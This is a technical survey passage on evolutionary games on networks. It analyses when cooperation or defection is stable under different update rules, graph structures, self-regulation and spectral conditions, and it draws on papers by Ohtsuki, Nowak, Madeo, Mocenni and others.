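In the first game, a player gains 3 by defecting against a cooperator but only 1 by defecting against a defector. The correction of 2 lies between these values, so cooperators do better than defectors when cooperators are rare and worse when they are common. In the second game, the gains are 1 against a cooperator and 8 against a defector, so cooperators do worse when rare and better when common. In a well-mixed population, both games end in full defection.

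A graph can also reduce cooperation. In Ohtsuki and Nowak's version of the snowdrift game, getting home is worth b to each driver and shovelling costs c, which the drivers split if both shovel. In a well-mixed population, cooperation persists as long as b > c. Under death-birth or imitation updating, any graph with k ≥ 3 raises the level of cooperation. Under birth-death updating, a graph raises it only if b/c exceeds 1.5, and with k = 4 cooperation dies out if b/c is below 7/6. Since pairwise comparison behaves like birth-death updating here, this fits with Roca and colleagues' finding that a lattice can lower cooperation in the snowdrift game when players use the replicator rule.

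Under the node-level replicator equation, a pure state is locally stable exactly when it is a strict Nash equilibrium. When players copy neighbours, neither condition implies the other. Full cooperation in the donation game is not a Nash equilibrium, but it is stable under death-birth updating if b/c > k. *Evolutionary stability on graphs* (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2008) gives an example of the opposite case, a game with R = 2, S = 0, T = 1 and P = 3. A lone defector earns 1 per game while cooperators playing each other earn 2, so full cooperation is a strict Nash equilibrium. But on a graph with k = 3 it is unstable under all three rules, because cooperators earn nothing from a neighbour who defects. In each game, defecting lowers the defector's own payoff by 1 but lowers the payoff of the neighbour it competes with by 2.

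### How accurate the approximation is

Pair approximation is exact on an infinite tree, which has no loops. A large random regular graph resembles such a tree because short loops are rare. On a graph with many short loops, a player's neighbours are often connected to one another, so the assumption that their strategies are independent fails.

Ohtsuki and Nowak tested the general stability conditions in 2008 with 10,000 players and w = 0.01. They switched 100 random players to the other strategy, gave each player an average of five chances to update, and counted how many players then used that strategy, averaging over 10,000 runs. On random regular graphs with k from 3 to 6, the predictions agreed well with the simulations. Lattices were less reliable:

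| Lattice | Shortest loop | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 neighbours | 6 links | very good |
| 4 neighbours | 4 links | fairly good |
| 6 neighbours | 3 links | poor |

These runs suit a local test because they measure whether a small group of invaders grows or shrinks at first, but they don't show where the population ends up. They also didn't use the donation game, so they support b/c = k only indirectly, as a special case of the formula they tested.

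Selection must be weak, but strong enough that Nw is much larger than 1, where N is the number of players, because the equation follows average frequencies and ignores chance. In the simulations, Nw was 100. In a small population, chance can eliminate a strategy that the equation favours, and the threshold shifts by an amount that depends on N.

All nodes must also have the same degree. Ohtsuki and Nowak note that in earlier simulations on random and scale-free networks, where degrees vary, b/c > k still worked when k was the average degree. They conjecture that their equation extends to many irregular graphs but do not prove it.

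### Communities with different degrees

Cassese moves towards irregular graphs by joining several regular communities, each with its own degree of at least 3, by a small number of links. The corrected equation averages h over the communities, weighting each by its share of the players. Cassese intends it for networks with at least 100,000 players, and concludes that under death-birth updating, b/c above the average degree is sufficient for cooperation. It isn't necessary, because if half the players have 3 neighbours and half have 9, the average degree is 6, but cooperation is already favoured under the averaged equation when b/c is above about 3.9.

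This conclusion depends on a questionable step in the derivation. The constant factor that Ohtsuki and Nowak drop depends on k, so in a network with several degrees it is no longer the same for everyone. Cassese averages it separately from the payoffs. If we keep it with each community's payoffs and start with the same share of cooperators everywhere, a community with degree k contributes in proportion to

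(b - kc)(k - 2)/(k - 1).

In the example, total cooperation then rises at first only if b/c exceeds about 6.8. At b/c = 6.5, which is above the average degree, it falls.

The communities' shares of cooperators are also unlikely to stay equal. If links between communities are rare enough, each community follows its own equation, and at b/c = 6.5 the players with 3 neighbours move towards cooperation while those with 9 move towards defection. Full defection then becomes unstable once b/c exceeds the smallest degree, but full cooperation becomes stable only once b/c exceeds the largest, a separation that an average cannot show.

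### Games in groups

In a public goods game, players two steps apart can belong to the same group. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (Wang, Perc and Szolnoki, 2024) extends the equation to such games with any number of strategies. As in Stojkoski and colleagues' model, each player hosts one game and joins the games its neighbours host. The derivation assumes weak selection and an infinite regular graph without triangles, so no two neighbours of a player are neighbours of each other.

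Wang and colleagues find that under pairwise comparison, a strategy grows if its players earn more than their neighbours, while under death-birth updating they must earn more than players two steps away. This is the same difference as in the donation game. Suppose cooperators pay c into each of their k + 1 games, and each game multiplies the total by r and divides it equally among the participants. If we count the contributions that reach each of two rivals, as before, cooperation spreads under death-birth updating when

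r > (k + 1)²/(k + 3).

For k = 4, this threshold is about 3.6. Under pairwise comparison, the threshold is r = k + 1 = 5, which is where the game stops being a dilemma, so the graph does not help cooperation.

With more than two strategies, full cooperation has to resist each alternative. In the paper's main example, some cooperators also give up some of their own payoff to punish defectors. Punishment cannot resolve the dilemma in a well-mixed population, because cooperators who leave the punishing to others do better than those who punish. On a regular graph, if punishment is stronger than a certain threshold, either defectors die out or the strategies replace one another in a cycle.

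### Networks that change with cooperation

The network has been fixed so far. In *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks* (Russell, Nugent and Bara, 2026), players interact more with cooperative partners. The link between players i and j quickly adjusts to a weight of (x_i + x_j)/2, the average of their cooperation levels. Players gradually move their own levels towards those of the players they interact with, and move faster towards those who earn more.

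Let m be the average cooperation level. A player at level y earns more than a player at a lower level x if

(b - c)m > c(x + y).

Once all players cooperate at nearly the same level, x + y is about 2m and the condition becomes b > 3c. More cooperative players lose more in each interaction but also attract more interactions, and above this threshold the extra interactions more than make up for the loss. On a fixed complete network, b has no effect, as in the well-mixed donation game.

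Crossing the threshold does not make full cooperation locally stable. Russell and colleagues prove that, without noise, the whole population converges to one shared level of cooperation. Any shared level is a steady state, because no player has a different neighbour to copy. If everyone slips from 1 to 0.99, they all stay at 0.99. The final level lies between the lowest and highest starting levels, so a population that starts near full defection stays near it even if b is very large. Small disturbances to full cooperation or full defection therefore don't grow, but they don't die out completely.

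The threshold instead affects the level the population settles at. Suppose a share s of the players starts at full cooperation and the rest at full defection. If b ≥ 3c and s lies between c/(b - c) and 1 - c/(b - c), average cooperation never falls. For b = 5c, this range is 25% to 75%. If payoffs do not affect copying, the final level is the square root of s(1 + s)/2, or 0.53 for s = 0.4. When s is in the range, the final level approaches 1 as players respond more strongly to payoffs.

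Adding random changes to each player's level of cooperation produces a steady distribution of levels. In the numerical results with weak noise, cooperation centres near 0.8 when b is at least 3c, but stays near 0 on a complete network. The paper proves linear stability only for much stronger noise. Its proof that the steady distribution exists requires a noise variance σ² above 4, whereas the numerical examples use 0.01. At variances above 4, the density of players varies by a factor of less than 1.7 between full defection and full cooperation. The proof therefore applies to populations spread almost evenly over all levels, not to the cooperative ones in the numerical results.

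### Links with their own state

In *Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback*, each link is either rich or depleted. Players on a rich link play a prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 2. On a depleted link they play a harmony game with R = 5, S = 1, T = 3 and P = 0. Cooperation tends to enrich links, which favours defection, while defection depletes them, which favours cooperation. Players average their payoffs over their links and update their strategies by pairwise comparison, and selection need not be weak.

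The stability test is complicated by a payoff that is undefined at each uniform state. A cooperator's payoff depends on what fraction of the links between cooperators are depleted. The model tracks these links as a share of all links, so the payoff formula divides by the share of cooperators. Both shares are zero at full defection, and the term becomes 0/0. The same happens to a defector's payoff at full cooperation.

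The remedy is to directly track d_CC, d_CD and d_DD, the fractions of links that are depleted among cooperator pairs, mixed pairs and defector pairs. These fractions remain finite as one strategy becomes rare, and the well-mixed version of the model gives equations for them. Each uniform state is stable if and only if a rare invader earns less than the residents and d_CD returns to its steady value after a small disturbance.

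In one of the paper's examples, 70% of the links are depleted at full defection, so a defector earns 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. When a defector copies a cooperator, its links keep their state for a while, so the state of a rare cooperator's links partly reflects earlier defection. About 57% of these links are depleted, and a rare cooperator earns 0.57, slightly too little to spread. At full cooperation, residents earn 3.55 and a rare defector earns 3.47. The second condition holds in both cases, so both states are stable. A fraction ω of all updates, 70% in this example, changes links instead of strategies. With the other parameters unchanged, both states stay stable as long as ω is above 5/13, or about 38%. Below that threshold, rare cooperators keep enough depleted links from their time as defectors to spread.

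Simulations on a complete network matched the result for ω = 70%. The population moved to full defection when it started with 20% cooperators or fewer, and to full cooperation when it started with 40% or more. On a sparse random regular graph with k = 10, however, cooperation increased from every starting point tested, including 1%. With k = 4, the population moved towards a mixture of cooperators and defectors. The local test fails on these sparse graphs because it assumes a well-mixed population.

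A pair approximation that also tracks the state of each link predicts both changes, but it is less accurate on a square lattice, where short loops are common. The paper describes its test at the uniform states as approximate because it does not prove that the depleted fractions settle at the assumed values as one strategy disappears.

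## Copying the best neighbour: tests without derivatives

In the previous section, players copied successful neighbours only with some probability. Unconditional imitation, the rule in Nowak and May's lattice model, is deterministic. All players update at the same time, and each takes the strategy of whoever scored highest among itself and its neighbours. If the best cooperator and the best defector tie, the player keeps its strategy.

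This rule has no Jacobian, because x_i can only jump between 0 and 1. The rule also depends only on the ranking of payoffs, so a lead of 0.01 has the same effect as a lead of 10. We can still ask whether a uniform state recovers when one player switches, but we have to follow the effects of that switch directly.

### Group size on a complete graph

*Evolutionary Games on Graphs and Discrete Dynamical Systems* calls a steady state an attractor if the system returns to it after any single player switches, however many steps the return takes. On a complete graph with n players, a lone cooperator earns (n - 1)S and each defector earns T + (n - 2)P. Everyone sees everyone else, so one step later all players have whichever strategy scored higher. The all-defect state therefore attracts if and only if

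(n - 1)S < T + (n - 2)P.

By the same argument, the all-cooperate state attracts if and only if

(n - 1)T < S + (n - 2)R.

In a very large group these conditions reduce to S < P and T < R, the same as in the replicator equation. Small groups favour defection, because a lone defector plays only cooperators, while every cooperator plays the defector in one of its few games. The table applies the conditions to the example payoffs from the first section.

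| Game | All-defect state attracts | All-cooperate state attracts |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | always | never |
| Snowdrift | with up to 5 players | never |
| Stag hunt | always | with 7 players or more |
| Harmony | with up to 4 players | with 5 players or more |

In the harmony game, a cooperator can switch to defection even though cooperating is always a player's best move. In a group of four, a lone cooperator earns 0.75 and each defector earns 0.77, so the cooperator copies them. It would have earned less than 0.75 by defecting from the start, but the rule only compares its payoff with its neighbours' payoffs.

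Switching all at once can also change the outcome. In the snowdrift game with 12 players, if exactly three cooperate, everyone earns 15 and nobody changes. With one or two cooperators, cooperators earn more, so all 12 players cooperate at the next step. With four to eleven, all 12 defect. No mixed state is attracting, and neither is full cooperation or full defection. If the players instead update one at a time in a fixed order, the number of cooperators moves to three from any mixed start and stays there. In larger groups, the share of cooperators at this resting point approaches the one third that the replicator equation predicts.

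### Beyond the complete graph

On a regular graph where each player has k neighbours, the same inequalities with k in place of n - 1 guarantee that a uniform state is attracting. They are no longer necessary, because cooperation can spread from a lone cooperator at first and still die out. The paper's example has 24 players with three neighbours each and R = 1, S = 0.88, T = 1.74 and P = 0. The lone cooperator earns 2.64 and its neighbours earn 1.74, so they copy it, but after ten steps everyone defects.

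On irregular graphs, it matters again whether players sum or average their payoffs. In a wheel, a hub is linked to every player on a surrounding ring. If the hub is the only defector, it earns T from each ring player, while each ring player earns 2R + S in total. With R = 6, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 2, averaging gives the hub 4 and each ring player 4.33, so full cooperation attracts on a wheel of any size. With summed payoffs, it attracts only on the smallest wheel, which has four players.

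Even when the all-defect state attracts, cooperation can last elsewhere in the state space. Epperlein, Siegmund and colleagues (2016), in *Coexistence equilibria of evolutionary games on graphs under deterministic imitation dynamics*, proved that for all relevant payoffs, some graph has a steady state containing both strategies. Švígler (2021), in *Dynamical Systems on Graphs*, explains that cooperation lasts because cooperators at the edge of a cluster, who earn less than the defectors next to them, copy neighbouring cooperators inside the cluster, who earn more than those defectors.

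The system may never settle. Epperlein and Švígler (2018), in *On Arbitrarily Long Periodic Orbits of Evolutionary Games on Graphs*, proved that with averaged payoffs, any game in which players always earn more against a cooperator than against a defector can produce cycles of any chosen length on a suitable graph. In their construction for the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation advances along a chain of tightly linked groups, one group per step. A defector linked to nearly all of these groups earns more with each step. Eventually it outscores every cooperator in the groups, they all copy it at once, and the advance starts again from the first group. In this game a lone cooperator always disappears when players average their payoffs, so the all-defect state passes its stability test even on these graphs, where cooperation keeps returning.

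### The Boolean derivative

In *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities*, Aydogmus (2026) builds a closer analogue of the Jacobian for a square lattice where each player has four neighbours. The payoffs are R = 1, P = 0, T = 1 + u and S = v, with u and v between -1 and 1. In the earlier notation, u is -sigma_C and v is -sigma_D. A player with m cooperating neighbours earns m + (4 - m)v by cooperating and m(1 + u) by defecting.

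The Boolean derivative of player i's next move with respect to player j is 1 if switching j's current move would change i's next move, and 0 otherwise. On a uniform background, the derivative is J_0 for a player's effect on itself and J_* for its effect on each neighbour. If the disturbed players are far apart, their effects add up, so the matrix of these derivatives predicts the next step exactly.

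The eigenvectors of this matrix are wave patterns across the lattice. A wave with frequencies k_x and k_y has the eigenvalue

J_0 + 2J_*(cos k_x + cos k_y).

This is largest for the uniform pattern, where both cosines are 1, so the spectral radius is J_0 + 4J_*. Switching one player also changes exactly J_0 + 4J_* players at the next step, so the Derrida slope s, the average one-step growth of a small disturbance, equals the spectral radius. The threshold is 1 instead of 0 because s is a multiplication factor per step.

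On the all-defect background, a lone cooperator earns 4v and its neighbours each earn 1 + u. If 4v < 1 + u, the cooperator switches back to defection and nobody copies it, so s = 0. If 4v > 1 + u, it keeps cooperating and all four neighbours copy it, so s = 5. The boundary is v = (1 + u)/4, which matches the condition for regular graphs with k = 4.

Full cooperation is less simple. A lone defector earns 4(1 + u) and the cooperators next to it earn 3 + v. Aydogmus takes the line where these are equal, v = 4u + 1, as the threshold for a defector's invasion, but that line only determines whether the defector survives. Its neighbours also see cooperators further away who earn 4, so they copy the defector only if u is positive. With u = -0.1 and v = 0.1, the defector earns 3.6, more than the 3.1 of its neighbours but less than 4, so it neither spreads nor disappears, and s is exactly 1. In the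 simulations that started with 80% cooperators, the boundary where s passes 1 follows Aydogmus's line, but the other defectors on those lattices would have to be the cause.

### One cooperator, two cooperators, four

By the same payoff formulas, two adjacent cooperators on an all-defect background each earn 1 + 3v, because each has one cooperating neighbour. Every defector next to the pair touches only one of them and earns 1 + u. The pair therefore grows if 1 + 3v > 1 + u, or v > u/3. This threshold is lower than the lone cooperator's for all payoffs in the range.

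A two-by-two block does better still, since each member has two cooperating neighbours. *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* (Hauert, 2002) shows that the block grows when T < 2 + 2S, which is v > (u - 1)/2 here. The table compares the cooperators' payoff with that of the defectors next to them.

| Cooperators added | Grows if | u = 0.5, v = 0.1 | u = 0.8, v = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | v > (1 + u)/4 | 0.4 against 1.5: dies | 1.2 against 1.8: dies |
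| Two side by side | v > u/3 | 1.3 against 1.5: dies | 1.9 against 1.8: grows |
| Two-by-two block | v > (u - 1)/2 | 2.2 against 1.5: grows | 2.6 against 1.8: grows |

In both examples the all-defect state is an attractor and s is 0, so it passes both tests as clearly as possible. Yet with u = 0.5 and v = 0.1, a block of four cooperators grows to 12, 20 and then 32 over the next three steps. The tests don't rule out this growth because they cover only isolated switches, and cooperators on this lattice depend on one another's support.

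### Disturbances that fade and chaos that persists

Most lattices are not uniform, so Aydogmus also measured s numerically. The lattices had 50 by 50 players, with 20%, 50% or 80% of them cooperators, placed at random. For each pair of payoffs u and v, Aydogmus copied a lattice, switched the strategies of a few random players in the copy, ran both lattices for one step and counted the differences. The counts were averaged over 30 starts. Longer runs showed whether the two lattices became identical again.

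| | Lattices become identical | Differences persist |
|---|---|---|
| s below 1 | ordered | subcritical chaos |
| s above 1 | temporary chaos | sustained chaos |

The boundaries between these regions are nearly straight lines in u and v. Aydogmus matches them to eight lines on which two competing players earn the same payoff, including those for the lone cooperator and the pair. Another of the eight is u = 1/3. Above it, a defector with three cooperating neighbours earns more than 4, so it outscores even a cooperator surrounded by cooperators. This line limits sustained chaos at all three starting densities.

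The match is informative but not a proof. Aydogmus treats a random lattice as a patchwork of small ordered patterns and assumes that s passes 1 when the first common pattern becomes unstable. The paper presents this as an estimate. Aydogmus uses verbal argument to decide which patterns are common at each density, and with eight lines to choose from, some agreement is easy to find.

Subcritical chaos matters most for a local test. Small disturbances shrink on average at the first step, but the two lattices never become identical again. The differences persisted on lattices of up to 200 by 200 players and in runs of up to 100,000 steps. At a starting density of 20%, subcritical chaos fills a small triangle of payoffs that includes u = 0.5 and v = 0.1. At 50%, it appears between the thresholds for the lone cooperator and the pair, a region that includes u = 0.8 and v = 0.3.

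Aydogmus concludes that small disturbances die out in this region while larger ones can sustain chaos, and compares this to a smooth flow of water that withstands slight disturbances but becomes turbulent after a strong one. The growing blocks in the table make this plausible. However, both measurements start from nearly identical lattices, and s covers only the first step from a random arrangement. Clusters that were rare at the start form later, and a small disturbance that survives the first step might grow once they exist. To decide between these explanations, one would have to vary the size of the disturbance on a lattice that has already settled into its long-run behaviour. Aydogmus leaves the critical size for future work.

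An s below 1 does not guarantee an orderly outcome, so it would be safer to test small clusters as well as single players. Hauert found that whether an isolated three-by-three cluster can grow is a useful rule of thumb for the long-run level of cooperation on a lattice.

### Sensitivity is not survival

Chaos in this sense means that a small change alters which players cooperate, though not necessarily how many. Alfaro and Sanjuán (2023), in *Hamming distance as a measure of spatial chaos in evolutionary games*, ran pairs of lattices that initially differed in one player, using Nowak and May's payoffs R = 1 and S = P = 0 with eight neighbours each. For T between 1.8 and 2, the difference spread at close to the maximum speed of two players in each direction per step, until the two patterns were about as unlike as two random ones with the same share of cooperators. But the average share of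 cooperators was the same in both lattices.

For other values of T, the difference stayed at or near zero, both above T = 2, where defectors take over completely, and at lower values, where cooperators persist in fixed or repeating patterns. A lattice that is insensitive to disturbance may therefore have lost all its cooperators or kept most of them.

Hauert measured the final share of cooperators on lattices of 51 by 51 players with four neighbours each, starting with 20% cooperators. The share changed sharply near the line where two-by-two blocks of cooperators start to grow. Updating players in random order instead of all at once made surprisingly little difference, unlike on the complete graph. The usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 become S = -0.5 and T = 2 when rescaled to R = 1 and P = 0. At that S, a block would need T below 1 to grow, and cooperation dies out.

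With T between 1 and 2, some clusters with diagonal edges can neither grow nor shrink. A population that starts with 80% cooperators often forms these clusters within a few steps. They last indefinitely and raise the final share of cooperators, even well outside the region where blocks grow. Hauert notes that the slightest randomness in the rule destroys them.

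## Other stable states: when both tests pass and defection remains

Even if full defection is unstable and full cooperation is locally stable, another stable state can keep some players defecting.

### A ring of four players

The self-regulated equation, in which each player also plays a game against itself with weight β, shows this with very few players. Put four players in a ring, with sigma_C = -2, sigma_D = 1 and β = 3. Write s_i for the sum of player i's two neighbours' cooperation levels. The equation becomes

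dx_i/dt = x_i(1 - x_i)(1 + 3x_i - s_i).

As before, a defector's eigenvalue in a pure state is the last bracket, and a cooperator's is minus that bracket.

| State | Defectors' eigenvalues | Cooperators' eigenvalues | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All defect | +1 | none | no |
| Cooperators and defectors alternate | -1 | -4 | yes |
| One defector, three cooperators | -1 | -3, -3, -2 | yes |
| All cooperate | none | -2 | yes |

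Both tests favour cooperation, but six other states are also stable: two in which cooperators and defectors alternate, and four with a single defector. Defection survives because its advantage over cooperation is larger when the neighbours cooperate. A defector would lose 2 by cooperating if both neighbours defect, and 4 if both cooperate. Self-regulation pushes it towards cooperation with a strength of 3, which is enough to overcome the first loss but not the second.

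Starting close to full defection doesn't determine the outcome either. If two opposite players start at 1% cooperation and the other two at 0.9%, all four end up cooperating. If the other two start at 0.7% instead, their cooperation rises for a while, then falls back to zero as their neighbours approach full cooperation. The threshold, found numerically, is about 0.78%.

We can also bound the basins of attraction. If everyone starts above 1/3, every bracket is positive and stays positive, so everyone reaches full cooperation. This covers (2/3)^4, or about 20%, of all starting points. If the cooperation levels of player i's neighbours add up to more than 1 + 3x_i, that player's cooperation falls while its neighbours' rises, so the gap widens and the player ends up defecting. This happens for at least one player in 11/54 of all starting points, also about 20%. Neither argument settles the other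 60%.

### When full cooperation attracts everyone

Madeo and Mocenni (2018) prove that a prisoner's dilemma has no such alternatives if every player meets the stronger condition β_i > ρk_i, where ρ is again the larger of |sigma_C/sigma_D| and its inverse.

The proof uses the function

V = -Σ log x_i,

which is zero at full cooperation and positive everywhere else. Its rate of change is

dV/dt = -Σ (1 - x_i)[g_i(x) - β_i f(x_i)],

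so it is enough to show that the square bracket is always positive. Let M be the larger of |sigma_C| and sigma_D, and m the smaller. The incentive f from a single opponent always lies between -M and -m. The neighbours together therefore contribute at least -k_i M, and the self-regulation term contributes at least β_i m. Their sum is positive whenever β_i exceeds k_i M/m, which is ρk_i. V then falls until everyone cooperates.

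On the ring, ρ = 2 and every degree is 2. Full cooperation becomes locally stable at β = 2, but the theorem guarantees full cooperation only above β = 4. The example with β = 3 lies between the two thresholds. The eigenvalue for a defector in the alternating state is β - 4, so this state remains stable up to the theorem's threshold.

The same is true on other networks when temptation is the stronger force, |sigma_C| > sigma_D, a case that Madeo and Mocenni call T-driven. Suppose β_i exceeds k_i for everyone but falls short of ρk_i for one player. If that player defects and everyone else cooperates, its eigenvalue is

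sigma_D(β_i - ρk_i),

which is negative, and all the cooperators' eigenvalues are negative too. A lone defector is therefore enough to prevent global stability, and the theorem's condition cannot be relaxed, apart from borderline cases.

In the opposite case, |sigma_C| < sigma_D, which they call P-driven, the condition is stricter than it needs to be. Defecting now pays less against cooperators than against defectors. The least cooperative player has neighbours at least as cooperative as itself, so its total incentive from them is at least k_i f(x_i). Its bracket is then at least

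(k_i - β_i)f(x_i),

which is positive if β_i > k_i, because f is negative. The lowest level keeps rising until everyone cooperates. With sigma_C = -1 and sigma_D = 2, the ring reaches full cooperation from every interior start as soon as β exceeds 2, although the published theorem still requires 4. Local stability of full cooperation at every player is enough here, and it is not enough in T-driven games.

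### Simulations with one β for everyone

Madeo and Mocenni simulated both kinds of game on Erdős-Rényi and scale-free networks, using 500 graphs of each type, each with 100 players and a mean degree of 10. A scale-free network has many players with few neighbours and a few large hubs. Starting levels were random, and all players had the same β, which ranged from 0 to 20. The payoffs were sigma_C = -2 and sigma_D = 1 in the T-driven game, and sigma_C = -1 and sigma_D = 2 in the P-driven game, so ρ was 2 in both. Even at β = 20, the theorem's condition holds only for players with fewer than 10 neighbours.

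Defection became rarer as β rose. In the T-driven game, the population split into full cooperators and full defectors. In the P-driven game, many players settled at intermediate levels of cooperation, and a few cooperators could lead their neighbours to cooperate. Full cooperation can fail in the P-driven game only if some player has at least β neighbours, by the argument about the lowest level. Convergence was slowest at intermediate values of β, where a small fraction of cooperators had just appeared.

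In the scale-free networks with β = 15, players with few neighbours cooperated and hubs defected. Players in between split into full cooperators and full defectors in the T-driven game, and cooperated partly in the P-driven game. The bounds in the proof explain most of this pattern. With β = 15 and ρ = 2, players with 7 neighbours or fewer move towards cooperation and players with more than 30 move towards defection, whatever their neighbours do. Only players with 8 to 30 neighbours respond to their neighbours' choices.

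This probably also explains a finding in Madeo and Mocenni's 2020 paper. When self-regulation is fairly weak, scale-free networks are more cooperative than Erdős-Rényi networks, which are more cooperative than regular ones. For a given mean degree, a scale-free network has more players with very few neighbours, and these players are the easiest to turn into cooperators.

If β_i = k_i for everyone, all the eigenvalues at both uniform states are zero and the linear test is inconclusive. The equation then simplifies to

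dx_i/dt = k_i(sigma_C + sigma_D)x_i(1 - x_i)(x̄_i - x_i),

where x̄_i is the average level of i's neighbours. In a P-driven game, sigma_C + sigma_D is positive and players move towards their neighbours' average. In a T-driven game it is negative and they move away from it. The 2018 simulations show both effects: the P-driven population converged to a shared level of partial cooperation that depended on the start, and the T-driven one divided into full cooperators and full defectors.

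### Mixed states and the graph's spectrum

More of the network than players' degrees enters the test once players mix, meaning that their levels lie strictly between 0 and 1.

Take the equation without self-regulation. In a stag hunt or a snowdrift game, a player is indifferent if its neighbours' average level is

x* = sigma_D/(sigma_C + sigma_D),

so there is a steady state in which everyone is at x*. The factor g_i is zero there, which removes the diagonal of the Jacobian. The off-diagonal entries no longer vanish, because x*(1 - x*) is positive. The whole Jacobian is

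J = qA, where q = sigma_C sigma_D/(sigma_C + sigma_D).

Its eigenvalues are those of the adjacency matrix multiplied by q, a result that Moraes attributes to Madeo and Mocenni's 2015 paper.

Without self-loops, the diagonal of A is zero, so the eigenvalues of A add up to zero. If the graph is undirected and has at least one edge, these eigenvalues are real and not all zero, so some are positive and others negative. J therefore has a positive eigenvalue whether q is positive or negative, so the mixed state is unstable.

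For the snowdrift payoffs used earlier, sigma_C = -2 and sigma_D = -1, so x* = 1/3 and q = -2/3. On the ring of four, the eigenvalues of A are 2, 0, 0 and -2, so those of J are -4/3, 0, 0 and 4/3. The population returns to one third if everyone moves up or down together, but the differences grow if neighbours move in opposite directions.

This differs from the well-mixed snowdrift game, which settles at one third cooperators. Even a complete graph does not restore the well-mixed result. Its adjacency matrix has eigenvalue N - 1 for the uniform pattern and -1 for every pattern of differences between players, so those differences still grow at rate 2/3. In the 2013 preprint, Madeo and Mocenni recover the ordinary replicator equation only if players average their payoffs, share one payoff matrix and all start at the same level. Members of one node's population never play each other, which removes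 the feedback that stabilises a mixture in an ordinary population. Adding cooperators to a node that already has many does not make cooperation less rewarding for that node's own members.

Self-loops bring that feedback back. With a common β, the self-regulation term is also zero at x*, and the Jacobian becomes

J = q(A - βI).

In a stag hunt, q is positive, and the mixed state is stable if β exceeds the largest eigenvalue of A. In a snowdrift game, β must be below the smallest eigenvalue, which is negative. A negative β represents a loop of positive weight, so members of the same node play each other.

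On the star with three outer players, the largest eigenvalue of A is √3, or about 1.73. In a stag hunt with sigma_C = sigma_D = 1 and β = 2, the state where everyone cooperates half the time is stable because β exceeds this eigenvalue. Full cooperation and full defection are both unstable because β exceeds the outer players' degree of 1. Madeo and Mocenni's 2021 paper on the stag hunt and the snowdrift game gives conditions under which this shared level of partial cooperation is locally stable, and shows that it is also globally stable.

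Differences between players can prevent a mixed state from existing. In the 2019 paper on self-loops by Madeo and colleagues, each player has its own payoffs and therefore its own indifference level x*. On a complete graph of N players without self-loops, a state in which everyone mixes can exist only if each player's x* is within 1/(N - 1) of the average. For 101 players, that is one percentage point.

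#### Some players mix and others don't

*On the Structure and Stability of Boundary Mixed Steady States* (Mocenni, Moraes and Santos, 2026) examines steady states in which some players are at 0 or 1 and the rest mix. The Jacobian row of a player at 0 or 1 is zero off the diagonal, so its diagonal entry is an eigenvalue. The remaining eigenvalues are those of the mixed players' block. With common payoffs, this block is the adjacency matrix of the mixed players alone, with each row i multiplied by x_i(1 - x_i)(sigma_C + sigma_D).

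If any two mixed players are neighbours, the block has eigenvalues of both signs and the state is unstable. If no mixed players are neighbours, the block is zero. Each mixed player then has only pure neighbours and is indifferent between its two strategies. As before, an indifferent player stays wherever a small shift puts it, and neighbours who strictly prefer their current strategies don't respond. The steady states therefore form a continuous line or surface, and none of them is locally stable.

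With two strategies, a partly mixed state is steady exactly when every mixed player satisfies the Nash condition. Mocenni and colleagues call such a state a boundary Nash equilibrium, since the condition doesn't apply to the pure players. With three strategies, a state can be steady even if a mixed player violates the Nash condition. In their example, a player mixes equally between two strategies that each earn 1. A third strategy would earn 2, but the player never adopts it because its share starts at zero and the equation keeps it there.

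### Where snowdrift games settle

Since mixing between neighbours is unstable, snowdrift players tend to settle on pure cooperation or pure defection. In the analysis in *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks*, any players who still mix at a state that isn't unstable must form an independent set, meaning that no two of them are neighbours. The paper illustrates this with a snowdrift-type game on a well-known karate club friendship network, where a few mixing players remain among pure cooperators and defectors.

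Such players are a borderline case, because a mixed player with N_C cooperating and N_D defecting neighbours is indifferent only if sigma_C N_C = sigma_D N_D. With sigma_C = -2 and sigma_D = -1, this requires exactly two defecting neighbours for each cooperating one. A tiny change in the payoffs makes indifference impossible, and the player then moves to a pure strategy.

Independent sets also describe the stable pure states. With these payoffs, a cooperator with N_C cooperating and N_D defecting neighbours is stable if N_D > 2N_C, and a defector is stable if N_D < 2N_C. On the ring of four, this means that no two cooperators can be neighbours and every defector needs at least one cooperating neighbour, so the cooperators must form an independent dominating set. Only the two alternating states meet these conditions. Half the players cooperate in each, compared with a third in a well-mixed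 population.

Moraes proves that this characterisation holds whenever sigma_C/sigma_D exceeds k_i - 1 for every player. If the inverse ratio exceeds k_i - 1 instead, the defectors form the independent dominating set. On a random graph with eight players and a mean degree of 4, nine of the 256 pure states are stable when sigma_C/sigma_D is above 4, but only two are stable when it is 2.

The network can therefore raise or lower cooperation in a snowdrift game, depending on where the population starts. On the star with three outer players and the same payoffs, there are two such stable states. In one, the outer players cooperate and the hub defects, so 75% of players cooperate. In the other, only the hub cooperates, so the share is 25%. The instability of both uniform states guarantees that the two strategies coexist, but it does not determine their proportions.

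### No cycles with two strategies

A population that reaches neither uniform state might also keep changing forever. *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks* concludes that this can't happen in two-strategy games, because all eigenvalues at steady states are real. The conclusion is correct, but real eigenvalues alone don't prove it, because they rule out spiralling close to a steady state but not a cycle further away.

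A function that rises along every path closes the gap. Let

W = ½(sigma_C + sigma_D)Σ_i Σ_j A_ij x_i x_j - sigma_D Σ_i k_i x_i.

On an undirected graph, the derivative of W with respect to x_i is g_i, so

dW/dt = Σ_i x_i(1 - x_i)g_i².

This is positive except at steady states, so a path can never return to a point it has left, which rules out cycles and chaos. Subtracting a similar term for each player's game against itself extends the argument to the self-regulated equation.

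For the ring with β = 3, the extended W is 0 at full defection, 5 in the alternating states, 5.5 with one defector and 6 at full cooperation. Paths climb from full defection towards several separate peaks of W. Full cooperation is the highest peak, but a path that reaches a lower one cannot move from there to full cooperation.

The argument works only if all players have the same payoffs. Suppose one player has sigma_C = sigma_D = 1 and wants to match its only neighbour, which has sigma_C = sigma_D = -1 and wants to differ. The product x_1(1 - x_1)x_2(1 - x_2) then stays constant, and the players' levels oscillate around one half forever.

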